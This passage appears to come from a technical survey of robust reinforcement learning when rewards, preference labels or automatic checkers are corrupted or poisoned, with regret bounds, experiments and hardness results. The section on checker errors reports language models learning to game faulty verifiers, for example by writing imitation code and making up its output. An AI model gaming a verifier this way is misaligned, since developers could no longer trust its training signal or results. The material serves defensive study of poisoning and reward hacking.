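| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff environment, the agent must avoid a dangerous edge, and the search found nothing better than its starting policy. In the action-hacking environment, three goals give rewards of 50, 10 and 5, and the action leading to the goal worth 50 is forbidden. The search steered the agent to the goal worth 5 because enforcing a route to the one worth 10 would have required a larger change. A designer who cares more about the original return can raise $\lambda$. The method needs an explicit table of states and a known model of the environment, so it doesn't yet apply to agents that use neural networks.

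### Learning how the agent responds

A leader who interacts with the same follower repeatedly can learn how it responds instead of guarding against every possibility. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) alternates between incentives that test the follower and incentives based on the current estimate of its type. The leader's average regret, measured against what a leader with full information would achieve, approaches the smallest possible value. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025), learning is the main goal. The leader chooses incentives that make different types of follower behave differently, and weighs the information gained against the cost.

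*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) considers a mediator who steers a large population of learning agents without knowing their rewards. The benchmark is a payment that cancels the differences between the agents' own rewards, making every option equally attractive. In the grid, this would mean adding 1 to path 1 in every round. The mediator aims to keep total spending beyond this benchmark growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average extra payment shrinks to zero. The payments therefore end up close to the tie that a one-shot leader should avoid. This is reasonable only because the mediator can keep observing the agents and correcting their behavior.

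When the follower is a learning algorithm that the designer can run, the designer doesn't need to assume a best response. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, fix the training algorithm and judge each choice of reward by the average result of the policies that the algorithm produces. The algorithm's behaviour also settles any ties. They estimate how a change in the design affects the result by adding zero-mean noise to the training rewards, which avoids differentiating through the training process. However, the resulting design is tuned to that algorithm, and a different learner could respond differently to the same reward.

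## Learning algorithms that tolerate a limited amount of corruption

Another kind of defence limits how much any false reward can change what the agent learns, without working out the true reward. It doesn't require a model of the attacker's goal, but the corruption must be rare, small in total, or random.

### Corruption budgets and regret

The guarantees depend on the corruption budget $C$, which is either the number of corrupted episodes, as in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), or the total size of the changes to rewards. An adversary can put the corruption wherever it does the most harm. Regret again means the total true return that the learner loses during training.

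Every learner has worst-case regret of at least order $C$. Suppose one of two actions always pays 1 and the other pays 0, and the attacker reports 0 for both during the first $C$ steps. The learner cannot tell the actions apart during those steps, so it loses at least $C/2$ in one of the two cases. An attacker who sees each action before changing its reward can do more damage. If only one of $d$ actions pays 1, this attacker needs to change the reward only when the learner picks that action, so the budget lasts about $dC$ steps if the learner tries all the actions equally often.

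Early upper bounds were much higher. The 2019 algorithm has regret of order $C\sqrt{SAT}$ plus a term in $C^2$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $T$ is the number of episodes. With a million episodes, 1,000 of them corrupt, $C\sqrt T$ is a million. If each episode can add at most 1 to the regret, the total can't exceed a million anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. A bound of order $\sqrt T+C$ would give about 2,000, ignoring constants. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) proves a bound of this form for a broad class of reward models and extends it to problems with several steps.

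### Uncertainty weighting, step by step

The method builds on an algorithm that He and colleagues introduced in 2022 for rewards that are linear in known features. Each option has a feature vector $\phi$ with $d$ entries and length at most 1, and its expected reward is $\phi^\top\theta$ for some unknown $\theta$. In each round $t$, the learner does the following:

1. It computes its uncertainty about each option, $u_t(\phi)=\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}\phi}$, where $\Sigma_t=I+\sum_{i<t}w_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top$. The uncertainty is small for options similar to those it has tried often.
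2. It estimates $\theta$ by weighted least squares, $\hat\theta_t=\Sigma_t^{-1}\sum_{i<t}w_i\phi_i r_i$.
3. It picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, $\phi^\top\hat\theta_t+\beta u_t(\phi)$.
4. It records the observed reward $r_t$ with weight $w_t=\min\{1,\ \alpha/u_t(\phi_t)\}$.

The last step makes the method robust by giving a reward full weight only if the learner was already fairly sure about that option. A false reward off by $c_i$ shifts the estimate for an option $\phi$ by at most $\alpha|c_i|\,u_t(\phi)$, so all the false rewards together shift it by at most $\alpha C\,u_t(\phi)$. With $\alpha=\sqrt d/C$, the shift is at most $\sqrt d\,u_t(\phi)$, which is similar to the margin $\beta u_t(\phi)$ that the learner needs anyway to allow for ordinary noise. Without the weights, the shift could be as large as $C\,u_t(\phi)$, so the margin would have to grow with $C$, which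 leads to regret of order $C\sqrt T$.

The drawback is that learning starts more slowly. If every option has its own separate feature and $\alpha=0.2$, the first reward for an option has a weight of 0.2, and rewards reach full weight only after about 40 tries of that option. Ignoring logarithmic factors, full-weight rounds contribute regret of order $d\sqrt T$ over training, and reduced-weight rounds contribute about $dC$.

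The algorithm needs a value for $C$, which a defender rarely knows. Setting it to $\sqrt T$ is a reasonable default, because the regret then stays at order $d\sqrt T$ and the guarantee covers any attack with less total corruption. However, the attack of Rangi and colleagues also requires changes of order $\sqrt T$, so this default may not stop it. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) runs several copies of a learner, each built for a different level of corruption. It ends the current phase of training when the copies' results differ by more than the assumed corruption could cause.

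*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) gives the best current bounds for linear rewards. In its setting, the true rewards can also change from round to round, and the attacker sees each action before corrupting its reward. Standard algorithms for changing rewards divide each observed reward by the probability of the chosen action. If the learner picks an action 1% of the time, a false reward of 1 counts as 100, and the attacker can wait for those rounds. With $K$ actions, the new algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}+dC$, compared with the previous best bound of $\sqrt{d^3T}+dC$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the first term of the new bound matches the best known rate without corruption, and the second matches a lower bound. The new algorithm also needs to know $C$.

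Some papers report regret that grows only with $\sqrt C$. This is consistent with the lower bound because they measure regret using the rewards after corruption. For example, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a bound whose main terms are $U+\sqrt{UC}$, where $U$ grows with the size of the problem and shrinks as the gap between the best and second-best actions widens. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) proves a corresponding lower bound with an adversary who shrinks the gap between two actions from $\Delta$ to about $1/(4\sqrt n)$ for $n$ rounds, so that the learner can't reliably tell which action is better. The learner loses about $\sqrt n$ by the corrupted rewards, which is of order $\sqrt{C/\Delta}$, but about $n\Delta$ by the true ones, which is of order $C$. The $\sqrt C$ bounds are therefore relevant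 when the rewards really change temporarily, as when a shop's customers behave unusually for a week, but not when a sensor gives false readings.

### Training a learner against attackers

These guarantees hold for every adversary within the budget, so the algorithms must guard against even very unlikely attacks. A learner trained on similar tasks and attacks may do better. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović test this idea in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. They start with a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), a neural network that predicts the best next action in a new task from a record of its past actions and rewards. Its parameters don't change during use, so it learns about the task only from this record, and an attacker can mislead it by falsifying the recorded rewards.

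In their model, the attacker can replace the reward at each step with probability $\varepsilon$, which is 0.4 in the main tests. The attacker sees the true reward, but the learner sees only the final number. The attacker tries to minimise the learner's true return and incurs a penalty if the average changes exceed a budget $B$. Training has three parts:

1. The transformer first learns from clean records of many tasks to predict the best action.
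2. The researchers then take 200 tasks and assign a separate attacker to each. In every round, the learner acts in all 200 tasks while the attackers falsify its rewards.
3. After each round, the attackers train on the true rewards to do more harm, and the learner trains on the false ones to predict the action that is really best. An oracle supplies the right answers.

The first test used bandits with five actions, each with an average reward between 0 and 1. The table shows total regret over 500 steps, with $B=3$. Choosing actions at random would give a regret of about 167. The attackers in the tests came from separate training runs and were new to the learner.

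| Learner | Attackers trained against the robust transformer | Attackers trained against Thompson sampling | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained transformer | 24.2 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary DPT | 63.6 | 62.0 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Trimmed-mean algorithm | 86.0 | 82.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |

Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, has no protection against corruption. The trimmed-mean algorithm has some because it discards the highest and lowest rewards for each action before averaging. It still did badly because an attacker can bias the average that remains after trimming. If the attacker makes 40% of an action's rewards very low and the learner trims 40% from each end, the remaining fifth consists of the lowest third of the honest rewards. With the noise in this test, their average is about 0.33 too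 low. The attacker can push another action's average up by the same amount, which is often enough to change which action ranks higher. The transformer has the advantage of having learned what rewards and attacks usually look like in these tasks.

In linear bandits with two features and ten actions, the adversarially trained transformer had a regret of 2.5 against its own attackers, compared with 37.5 for an algorithm designed to resist corruption and 37.7 for the ordinary version of that algorithm. The gains were smaller in a 5×5 gridworld with two goals, worth 1 and 2, where the transformer earned 242 per episode. The ordinary DPT earned 216, and natural policy gradient, a standard algorithm that learned over 100 episodes in each task, earned 237. Without an attack, adversarial training lowered the transformer's return from 307 to 267. In a 3D navigation task, the adversarially trained transformer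 earned 105 under attack, compared with 84 for a standard algorithm that learned over 100 episodes.

All these attackers followed a fixed rule for changing rewards. The researchers also trained *adaptive* attackers, which are transformers that read the record of the task so far and adjust their changes. These attackers raised the robust transformer's bandit regret to 88, close to Thompson sampling's 90. Training the robust transformer against adaptive attackers lowered its regret under attack to 37, but raised its regret without an attack from 14 to 21. The protection is therefore good only against the kinds of attack that the designer includes in training.

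The need for an oracle also limits the method. When the researchers replaced 30% of the oracle's actions with the second-best action, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41. The method has no formal guarantee, and each experiment used only one contamination rate and one budget.

### Wrong labels in preference data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the corrupt data are usually people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. In a common model, a person prefers output $z$ to output $z'$ with probability $\sigma(r(z)-r(z'))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Training a reward model then means finding the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most likely. A wrong label can have a large effect if it strongly contradicts the learned rewards, because $r$ has to change a lot to make that label likely.

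Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, gives each comparison its own error term $\delta_i$ and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(z_w)-r(z_l)+\delta_i\big)+\lambda|\delta_i|,$$

where $z_w$ is the output that the person chose and $z_l$ the one they rejected. The absolute value is an L1 penalty, which keeps most of the error terms at exactly zero. For a given reward model, the best error term has a simple formula:

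$$\delta_i=\max\big\{\log(1/\lambda-1)-r(z_w)+r(z_l),\ 0\big\}.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the logarithm is zero, so $\delta_i$ is positive only when the reward model ranks the pair in the opposite order from the label, and it then exactly offsets the difference in reward. In ordinary training, the label's influence on the model has weight $1-\sigma(r(z_w)-r(z_l))$, which approaches 1 when the model strongly favors the opposite order. With the error term, this weight cannot exceed $\lambda$. R3M therefore limits the influence of suspicious labels without deleting them, and it requires almost no extra computation.

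The guarantee covers one-step problems with a finite table of rewards. If $s$ of the $n$ labels are wrong, the squared error of the learned reward is at most of order $(s+|S||A|)/n$. With 100,000 labeled comparisons and 1,000 state-action pairs, up to about 1,000 wrong labels would leave the error at the same order as with clean data. But if 10% of the labels are wrong, the bound does not approach zero as the number of labels grows.

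The R3M experiments used three simulated robots and artificial labels, and measured performance as a share of what training on the true reward achieves. When the labels were noisiest for pairs of similar quality, R3M raised the result for one robot from 0.36 to 0.65. It helped much less when the 25% of pairs that differed most in quality were all labelled wrongly. The three robots then reached only 0.16 to 0.26, compared with 0.08 to 0.21 for ordinary training.

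They also applied R3M to Llama-2 7B, a language model, using existing human preference data. Another model judged the responses. R3M raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% in dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% in summarisation. Discarding doubtful labels and retraining did slightly better in summarisation, at 62.6%, but took twice as much computation. R3M assigned error terms to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels.

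More recent evidence suggests that errors that depend on the content of the outputs remain a problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which such errors substantially weakened a leading noise-robust method in some settings, and in those settings a method with no explicit protection often did better. Label-flipping attacks are also a concern, because an attacker trying to flip as few labels as possible will choose the comparisons that matter most.

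### Correcting for checkers that sometimes err

As before, let $\rho^+$ be the probability that an automatic checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a right one. Random errors then multiply every difference in expected reward by $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for GRPO, a popular training method that samples several answers to each question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, then on average

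$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise only slows this down. At $J=0.5$, training takes roughly twice as long. If $J$ is zero there is no systematic progress, and if it is negative the wrong answers take over. Experiments on writing Python code showed the same change of direction at $J=0$.

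In practice, noise also tends to lower the final accuracy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens whenever training includes a fixed penalty for moving away from the original model. By the paper's formula, with $\rho^+=0.1$, $\rho^-=0.2$ and a penalty weight of 1, a model that starts at 50% accuracy settles at about 82%, compared with nearly 100% without noise. With a weight of 0.1, the difference is negligible, so losses under a light penalty more likely come from stopping training before it converges.

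Their remedy is to replace each observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

In the same example, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer then earns $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$ on average, and a wrong one earns $0.1\times1.29-0.9\times0.14=0$. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which would cancel this correction, so the researchers either estimate the noise-free standard deviation or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division. The table shows accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems after training with Dr. GRPO and artificial noise.

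| $\rho^+,\ \rho^-$ | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

With clean rewards, the models reached 74.3% and 65.7%. In two rows, the corrected Llama model did better than it did with clean rewards, which removing noise can't explain. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Another possible explanation is that it changes the balance between the reward and the penalty for leaving the original model. In Dr. GRPO, the correction only multiplies every reward difference by $1/J$, which strengthens the reward relative to that penalty. As *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points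 out, the Adam optimiser ignores the overall scale of the gradient, so this change of balance may be the correction's main effect. A fairer baseline would tune the penalty separately for uncorrected training.

With real reward models as checkers, El Mansouri and colleagues first estimated the two error rates on a fifth of the training questions, for which they knew the right answers. The correction then raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics with Dr. GRPO, and by 0.1 to 1.5 points in programming. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a correction that needs only $\rho^-$. According to Gupta and Joshi, this second correction estimates the rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second checker. When a checker wrongly rejected certain formats, it raised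 the score from 20.4 to 31.2, but with real checkers it raised the score by only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Error rates can also change during training. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a checker accepts more wrong answers as the model learns to satisfy partial checks, so earlier estimates of its error rate become unreliable. One alternative is to train only on answers that pass a stricter statistical test. In *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026), one such method reached 72.9% to 74.2% accuracy under five types of noise, compared with 71.3% to 72.4% for noise correction. However, it covered only about 40% of the answers, compared with at least 80% for noise correction.

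### Errors the model can learn to trigger

The corrections assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this is false by adding specific faults to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors only delayed learning. Rejecting right answers in a certain format also only delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format.

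Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. A checker that accepted answers close to the right one was accepting almost every wrong answer by step 50. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so the model stopped improving. The earlier collapse with the word "python" occurred because the model began to write imitation code and make up the code's output. Rewarding the word "Certainly" did less harm because the model could add it to an otherwise correct solution. In one comparison, a checker that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer led to collapse. Another accepted errors on both sides and had a higher error rate, but it led only to a plateau, so a low error rate at the start does not guarantee safety.

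Gupta and Joshi found no test of either reward correction against errors of this kind. Using a trusted checker helps, but it may have to be used often. In the arithmetic tests, using one every ten steps meant that learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing collapse required using one every two steps. Another approach is to train the checker on known tricks. In one study, this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it, but a new search found other tricks that fooled the improved checkers 9% to 31% of the time.

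### What the same amount of corruption can do

Suppose two actions succeed 60% and 40% of the time. If 30% of the results flip at random, the observed success rates are 54% and 46%. The first action still looks better, but the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8, so the learner needs about six times as much data to detect it.

An adversary who chooses which results to flip can do far more harm with fewer changes. Changing 20% of the results can make the first action appear to succeed 40% of the time and the second 60%, and no algorithm can distinguish this from a world in which the second action really is better. If the adversary can make only $C$ changes, the deception lasts about $5C$ steps and the learner loses 0.2 per step, or $C$ in total. Without a limit, the deception never ends and $C$ grows in proportion to $T$. The bounds from the start of this section still hold, but they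 then allow the learner to lose as much as it would without any defence.

A targeted attacker may need even fewer changes, because it can leave the target action's rewards as they are. A learner built for a corruption budget of $C$ explores for longer, so the attacker has to corrupt the rewards more, but an attacker who exceeds $C$ can still succeed. The defender then needs other evidence about the true reward, such as the traces that an attack leaves in the observed rewards when it minimises total corruption.

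## Computational cost and hardness

Some of the problems in the preceding sections are linear programs that a laptop can solve in seconds, while close variants are NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size) would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose answers can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. NP-hardness describes the worst case, though, so a solver may still handle many instances well.

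A variant is usually hard because its search space is not convex. In a linear program, the solver searches a single convex set, so it can keep improving a solution without getting stuck at a local optimum. In the hard variants, the search space consists of many convex pieces, such as one for each policy the agent might adopt, and the solver must also find which piece contains the answer. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of states.

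In this section, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions.

### Max-min and minimax regret

Finding a max-min policy over a polytope of rewards takes one linear program, with one unknown for each state-action pair and one for each inequality that defines the polytope. With 100 states, four actions and an upper and lower limit on every reward, the program has 1,200 unknowns and 500 equations, which is small for modern software.

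Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing minimax regret over the same polytope is NP-hard. If either the adversary's reward or its comparison policy is fixed, finding the other is a linear program. Regan and Boutilier describe choosing both together as a non-convex quadratic program. Solving the problem one stage at a time, as ordinary planning does, would make the adversary too powerful by letting it pick a different reward at each stage.

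Regan and Boutilier's exact method has a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair, recording whether the comparison policy takes that action in that state. If it does, an inequality ties the value of the state to the value of the action. If it doesn't, a large constant switches the inequality off. The random test problems, with 10 states and five actions, needed 50 such variables, and the server problem, with 90 states and 10 actions, would have needed 900. Regan and Boutilier considered the exact method feasible only for small problems.

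For the server problem, the researchers let the variables take fractional values, and each minimax-regret computation took under three seconds. Fractional values can add part of the large constant to the state values, so the program overestimates the comparison policy's performance. The researchers therefore kept only the reward that the program found and used ordinary planning to compute the best return under it.

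That reward is always plausible, but it may not be the most damaging one, so the procedure can stop too early. Its final figure is still a lower bound on minimax regret, but the procedure no longer gives an upper bound, so the chosen policy may have more regret than that figure.

Listing the nondominated policies avoids the yes-or-no variables, but the computation then grows with the length of the list. With eight reward parameters, the list averaged 6,116 policies, so one exact search for the adversary's best reply would require solving 6,116 small linear programs. The approach is practical mainly when a few parameters determine the reward.

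Reward elicitation involves a tradeoff between computing time and people's time. Max-min policies were much faster to compute in these tests, but the questions based on them were less informative. Regret becomes faster to compute as answers narrow the set of plausible rewards, and recomputing it only after every few questions can save more time.

### Reversing an attack

The defence against a Euclidean poisoning attack is a linear program, for which Banihashem and colleagues give a worst-case cost of order $S^4A^4$. The count has two parts:

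- The defender needs the occupancy measures of the target policy and its $S(A-1)$ neighbours. Each one requires solving $S$ linear equations in $S$ unknowns, which takes about $S^3$ operations. The total is of order $S^4A$.
- The linear program has $SA$ unknowns and about as many constraints. The researchers take the worst-case cost of a program of this size to be the fourth power of $SA$, or $S^4A^4$, which dominates the total.

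They timed the defence on longer versions of the four-state chain, using a laptop with 4 gigabytes of memory.

| States | Computing the attack | Computing the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 s | 0.05 s |
| 20 | 0.01 s | 0.17 s |
| 50 | 0.04 s | 0.56 s |
| 100 | 0.13 s | 1.83 s |

The defence took 3.3 times as long with 100 states as with 50, whereas fourth-power scaling would make it take 16 times as long. The defence took longer than the attack partly because the defender must first identify the target policy, the margin and the neighbouring policies that score lower by exactly that margin.

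If the attacker minimised the sum of changes, the defender must find which state-action pairs to ban. The defender solves at most one linear feasibility problem per pair, then does ordinary planning with the remaining pairs, so the running time is still polynomial.

The mathematics of the general case shows why other norms cause trouble. For a known $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, the plausible true rewards are

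$$R=\hat R+u_p\Big(\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\lambda_{s,a}\,d_{s,a}\Big),\qquad u_p(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)\,|x|^{1/(p-1)},\qquad \lambda_{s,a}\ge 0,$$

where $u_p$ applies to each entry of the vector separately. A policy is safe if no choice of the weights $\lambda$ lowers its return below its return under $\hat R$. When $p=2$, the function $u_p$ changes nothing, so the effects of the directions $d_{s,a}$ simply add up. The defender can check each direction on its own, because a sum of harmless effects is harmless.

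As $p$ grows, the exponent $1/(p-1)$ approaches zero, so the size of each entry matters less, and in the limit only its sign matters. Two directions that are harmless separately can combine into a harmful pattern of signs, and the number of patterns can be exponential. Banihashem and colleagues prove that computing the defence is NP-hard when the attacker minimises the largest change, or when the defender knows only that $p$ is finite. They don't determine whether it is NP-hard for other known norms, such as $p=3$.

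Their proofs encode 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", is satisfied. Each variable corresponds to two of the weights, and the environment is built so that the adversary does well only if one weight in each pair is large and the other small. Which weight is large determines whether the variable is true or false. Each clause has its own state that contributes to the harm only if the weights satisfy the clause. The adversary can therefore make the target policy's return arbitrarily low exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

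It is therefore NP-hard even to decide whether trusting the poisoned reward is safe. The hardness applies only to finding the best guarantee. The cruder rule of avoiding the target policy's actions requires solving only one planning problem and still gives a guarantee for every finite $p$.

### Leader-follower reward design

A leader who wants the follower to adopt a particular policy can use a linear program to find a reward that induces it, if such a reward exists. Choosing the best behaviour to induce is much harder. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* credits Ben-Porat and colleagues (2024) with proving this problem NP-hard and developing a polynomial-time approximation algorithm for it.

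In an ordinary leader-follower game where the follower has a short list of possible actions, the leader can solve one linear program for each action, finding the best strategy that makes that action a best response, and then pick the best result. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that this takes polynomial time. The same approach works in principle for an MDP, but it requires one linear program for every deterministic policy, which is more than a million for 10 states and four actions.

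The standard mixed-integer program replaces this list with $SA$ yes-or-no variables, one for each state-action pair.

Finding the allocation with the widest margin requires a second program, with $2K$ sets of state values for $K$ decoys. With 100 states, four actions and two decoys, the number of inequalities rises from 400 to 1,600. The same 400 yes-or-no variables are enough because the follower's behaviour must be the same in all $2K$ cases. Since the difficulty comes from these variables, the second program need not be much slower than the first. This fits the paper's finding that the robust method did not significantly increase computation in its tests.

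### Why admissible policy teaching is hard to approximate

Designing rewards to force one target policy is a convex problem when every policy reaches every state. In admissible policy teaching, the designer needs some admissible policy to beat every forbidden one by the margin $\epsilon$. The rewards that achieve this for a given admissible policy form a convex set, but the full set of feasible rewards is the union of these sets, and there may be exponentially many of them.

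Banihashem and colleagues prove that even a rough answer is NP-hard to find. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems where a change of size $\xi$ is enough from problems where the smallest sufficient change exceeds

$$\xi\,\sqrt{(SA)^{1-p}}.$$

The factor approaches $\sqrt{SA}$ as $p$ approaches zero. With 100 states and four actions, $\sqrt{SA}$ is 20. The result holds for any fixed positive margin and any fixed discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, even when the designer doesn't care about the original return.

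The proof starts from a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets. Given $3k$ elements and a collection of triples, the task is to choose $k$ triples that together contain every element exactly once. For example, with the elements 1 to 6 and the triples $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{3,4,5\}$ and $\{4,5,6\}$, the first and third triples are a solution. The proof turns the puzzle into a reward design problem with three kinds of state:

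1. Each element has a state where the agent can either move to a triple that contains the element or take a forbidden action.
2. Each triple has a state with an original reward of 0. Moving to a triple beats the forbidden action by the required margin only if the designer raises that triple's reward to about 1.
3. A checking state has a forbidden action that sends the agent to a random triple. This action becomes too attractive if the raised rewards add up to much more than $k$.

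The element states require the designer to raise the reward of at least one triple for each element, while the checking state limits the designer to about $k$ triples. Only an exact cover satisfies both constraints, and choosing which triples to raise is the hard part. If an exact cover exists, the designer raises $k$ rewards by 1 each, a change of $\sqrt k$ in Euclidean distance ($\sqrt 2$ in the example).

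If the third triple were $\{2,5,6\}$ instead, no two triples would cover all six elements, and raising all three would violate the limit. The designer would then have to change rewards in the element states, the checking state or the states that follow them. The construction includes many copies of these states, each needing its own correction, but only one copy of each triple. Adding copies therefore increases the total reward change required when no exact cover exists but not when one does, which produces the large gap in the theorem.

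The surrogate problem, in which the designer picks one admissible policy to enforce, is equally hard to approximate. The local search avoids this hardness by not guaranteeing that it will find the best policy. Each time it adopts a new policy, it permanently bans one action in one state, so it can adopt at most $SA$ new policies. It tries at most $S$ alternatives between adoptions, so it solves $O(S^2A)$ convex programs. The largest test problem, with grass and mud, had 24 states.

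Banihashem and colleagues also give bounds on what the best solution to the surrogate problem would cost. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in original return between the best policy and the best admissible one. The size of the reward change plus $\lambda$ times the loss in return is at least $(\lambda+\frac{1-\gamma}{2})\Delta$ and at most

$$\Big(\lambda+\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\Big)\Delta+\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{SA}.$$

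With $\lambda=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\mu_{\min}=0.05$, the lower bound is $1.05\Delta$ and the upper bound is at least $21\Delta$, so the range is wide.

None of this hardness applies when actions don't affect the next state, because finding each state's threshold takes little more than sorting the rewards of its actions.

### Repeated planning and extra training

Inverse reward design takes a lot of computation for a different reason. It has to plan repeatedly to evaluate the normalising constant $Z(w)$. The robot's behaviour under a sampled proxy doesn't depend on the candidate true reward, so the method can compute that behaviour once and reuse it for every candidate. With 1,000 sampled proxies and 1,000 candidates, it needs about 2,000 planning runs, one for each proxy and one for each candidate, instead of a million. The demonstration approximation needs one run of a randomised form of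 planning for each candidate.

The number of candidates is a bigger problem. In the Lavaland tests with 50 numbers per cell, allowing just two values for each weight would give $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) candidates, so the method has to sample.

The max-min method for correlated proxies has a formula for the worst-case reward, and its linear version has only three multipliers to solve for, regardless of the environment's size. Most of the added computation comes from training the discriminator for longer.

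The table compares the methods. A dash means that the report of the method includes no test.

| Method | Problem class | Worst-case cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min over a polytope | Linear program | Polynomial | 328 sensor placements |
| Minimax regret, exact | NP-hard | Exponential, with $SA$ yes-or-no variables | 10 states, 5 actions |
| Minimax regret, fractional variables | Linear program in each round | No guarantee of reaching the optimum | 90 states, 10 actions |
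| Minimax regret, partial list of policies | Linear programs | Grows with the list, which may be exponentially long | 256 states, 500 policies |
| Reversing a Euclidean attack | Linear program | Order $S^4A^4$ | 100 states, 2 actions |
| Reversing an attack on the sum of changes | Up to $SA$ linear programs | Polynomial | – |
| Reversing an attack with an unknown or maximum norm | NP-hard | Exponential | – |
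| Inverse reward design | Repeated planning | One planning run per proxy and candidate | Grid maps, 50 numbers per cell |
| Decoys with the widest margin | Mixed-integer program | Exponential | 10×10 grid |
| Admissible policy teaching, local search | NP-hard to approximate | Order $S^2A$ convex programs, without a guarantee of the best policy | 24 states |
| Max-min with correlated proxies | Neural network training | No bound for neural networks | Simulators and a language model |

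The exponential entries describe the best known exact methods. No proof rules out faster ones.

### What function approximation gives up

Most of the exact methods need a table with an entry for every state-action pair. Larger problems require function approximation, usually with a neural network that represents the policy or its values. One drawback is losing the proof that the policy is optimal. A linear programming solver provides this proof by also returning a solution to the dual problem, which certifies that no policy does better. The return is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the weights of a network, so training can stop at a poor policy without any sign that a better one exists.

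Approximating the adversary is more dangerous than approximating the policy. A designer who has a mediocre policy but evaluates it correctly knows how bad it could be, whereas if the adversary's search misses the worst reward, the policy looks safer than it is. The fractional version of minimax regret has this weakness, and a neural network that searches for damaging rewards would have it too.

A designer can recover part of the guarantee by testing the finished policy on a fixed list of rewards. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the rewards are linear in known features. The designer can record the features in $n$ new episodes and use the same recordings to estimate the policy's return under all $K$ rewards. With 95% confidence, every estimate is within

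$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the true value. For 1,000 rewards and 10,000 episodes, this is about 0.023. The check covers only the rewards on the list, and it doesn't show whether another policy would do better. Checking regret is much more expensive, because the designer also needs the best possible return under each reward. That could mean 1,000 more training runs, and any run that falls short of the best policy would make the regret look too small.
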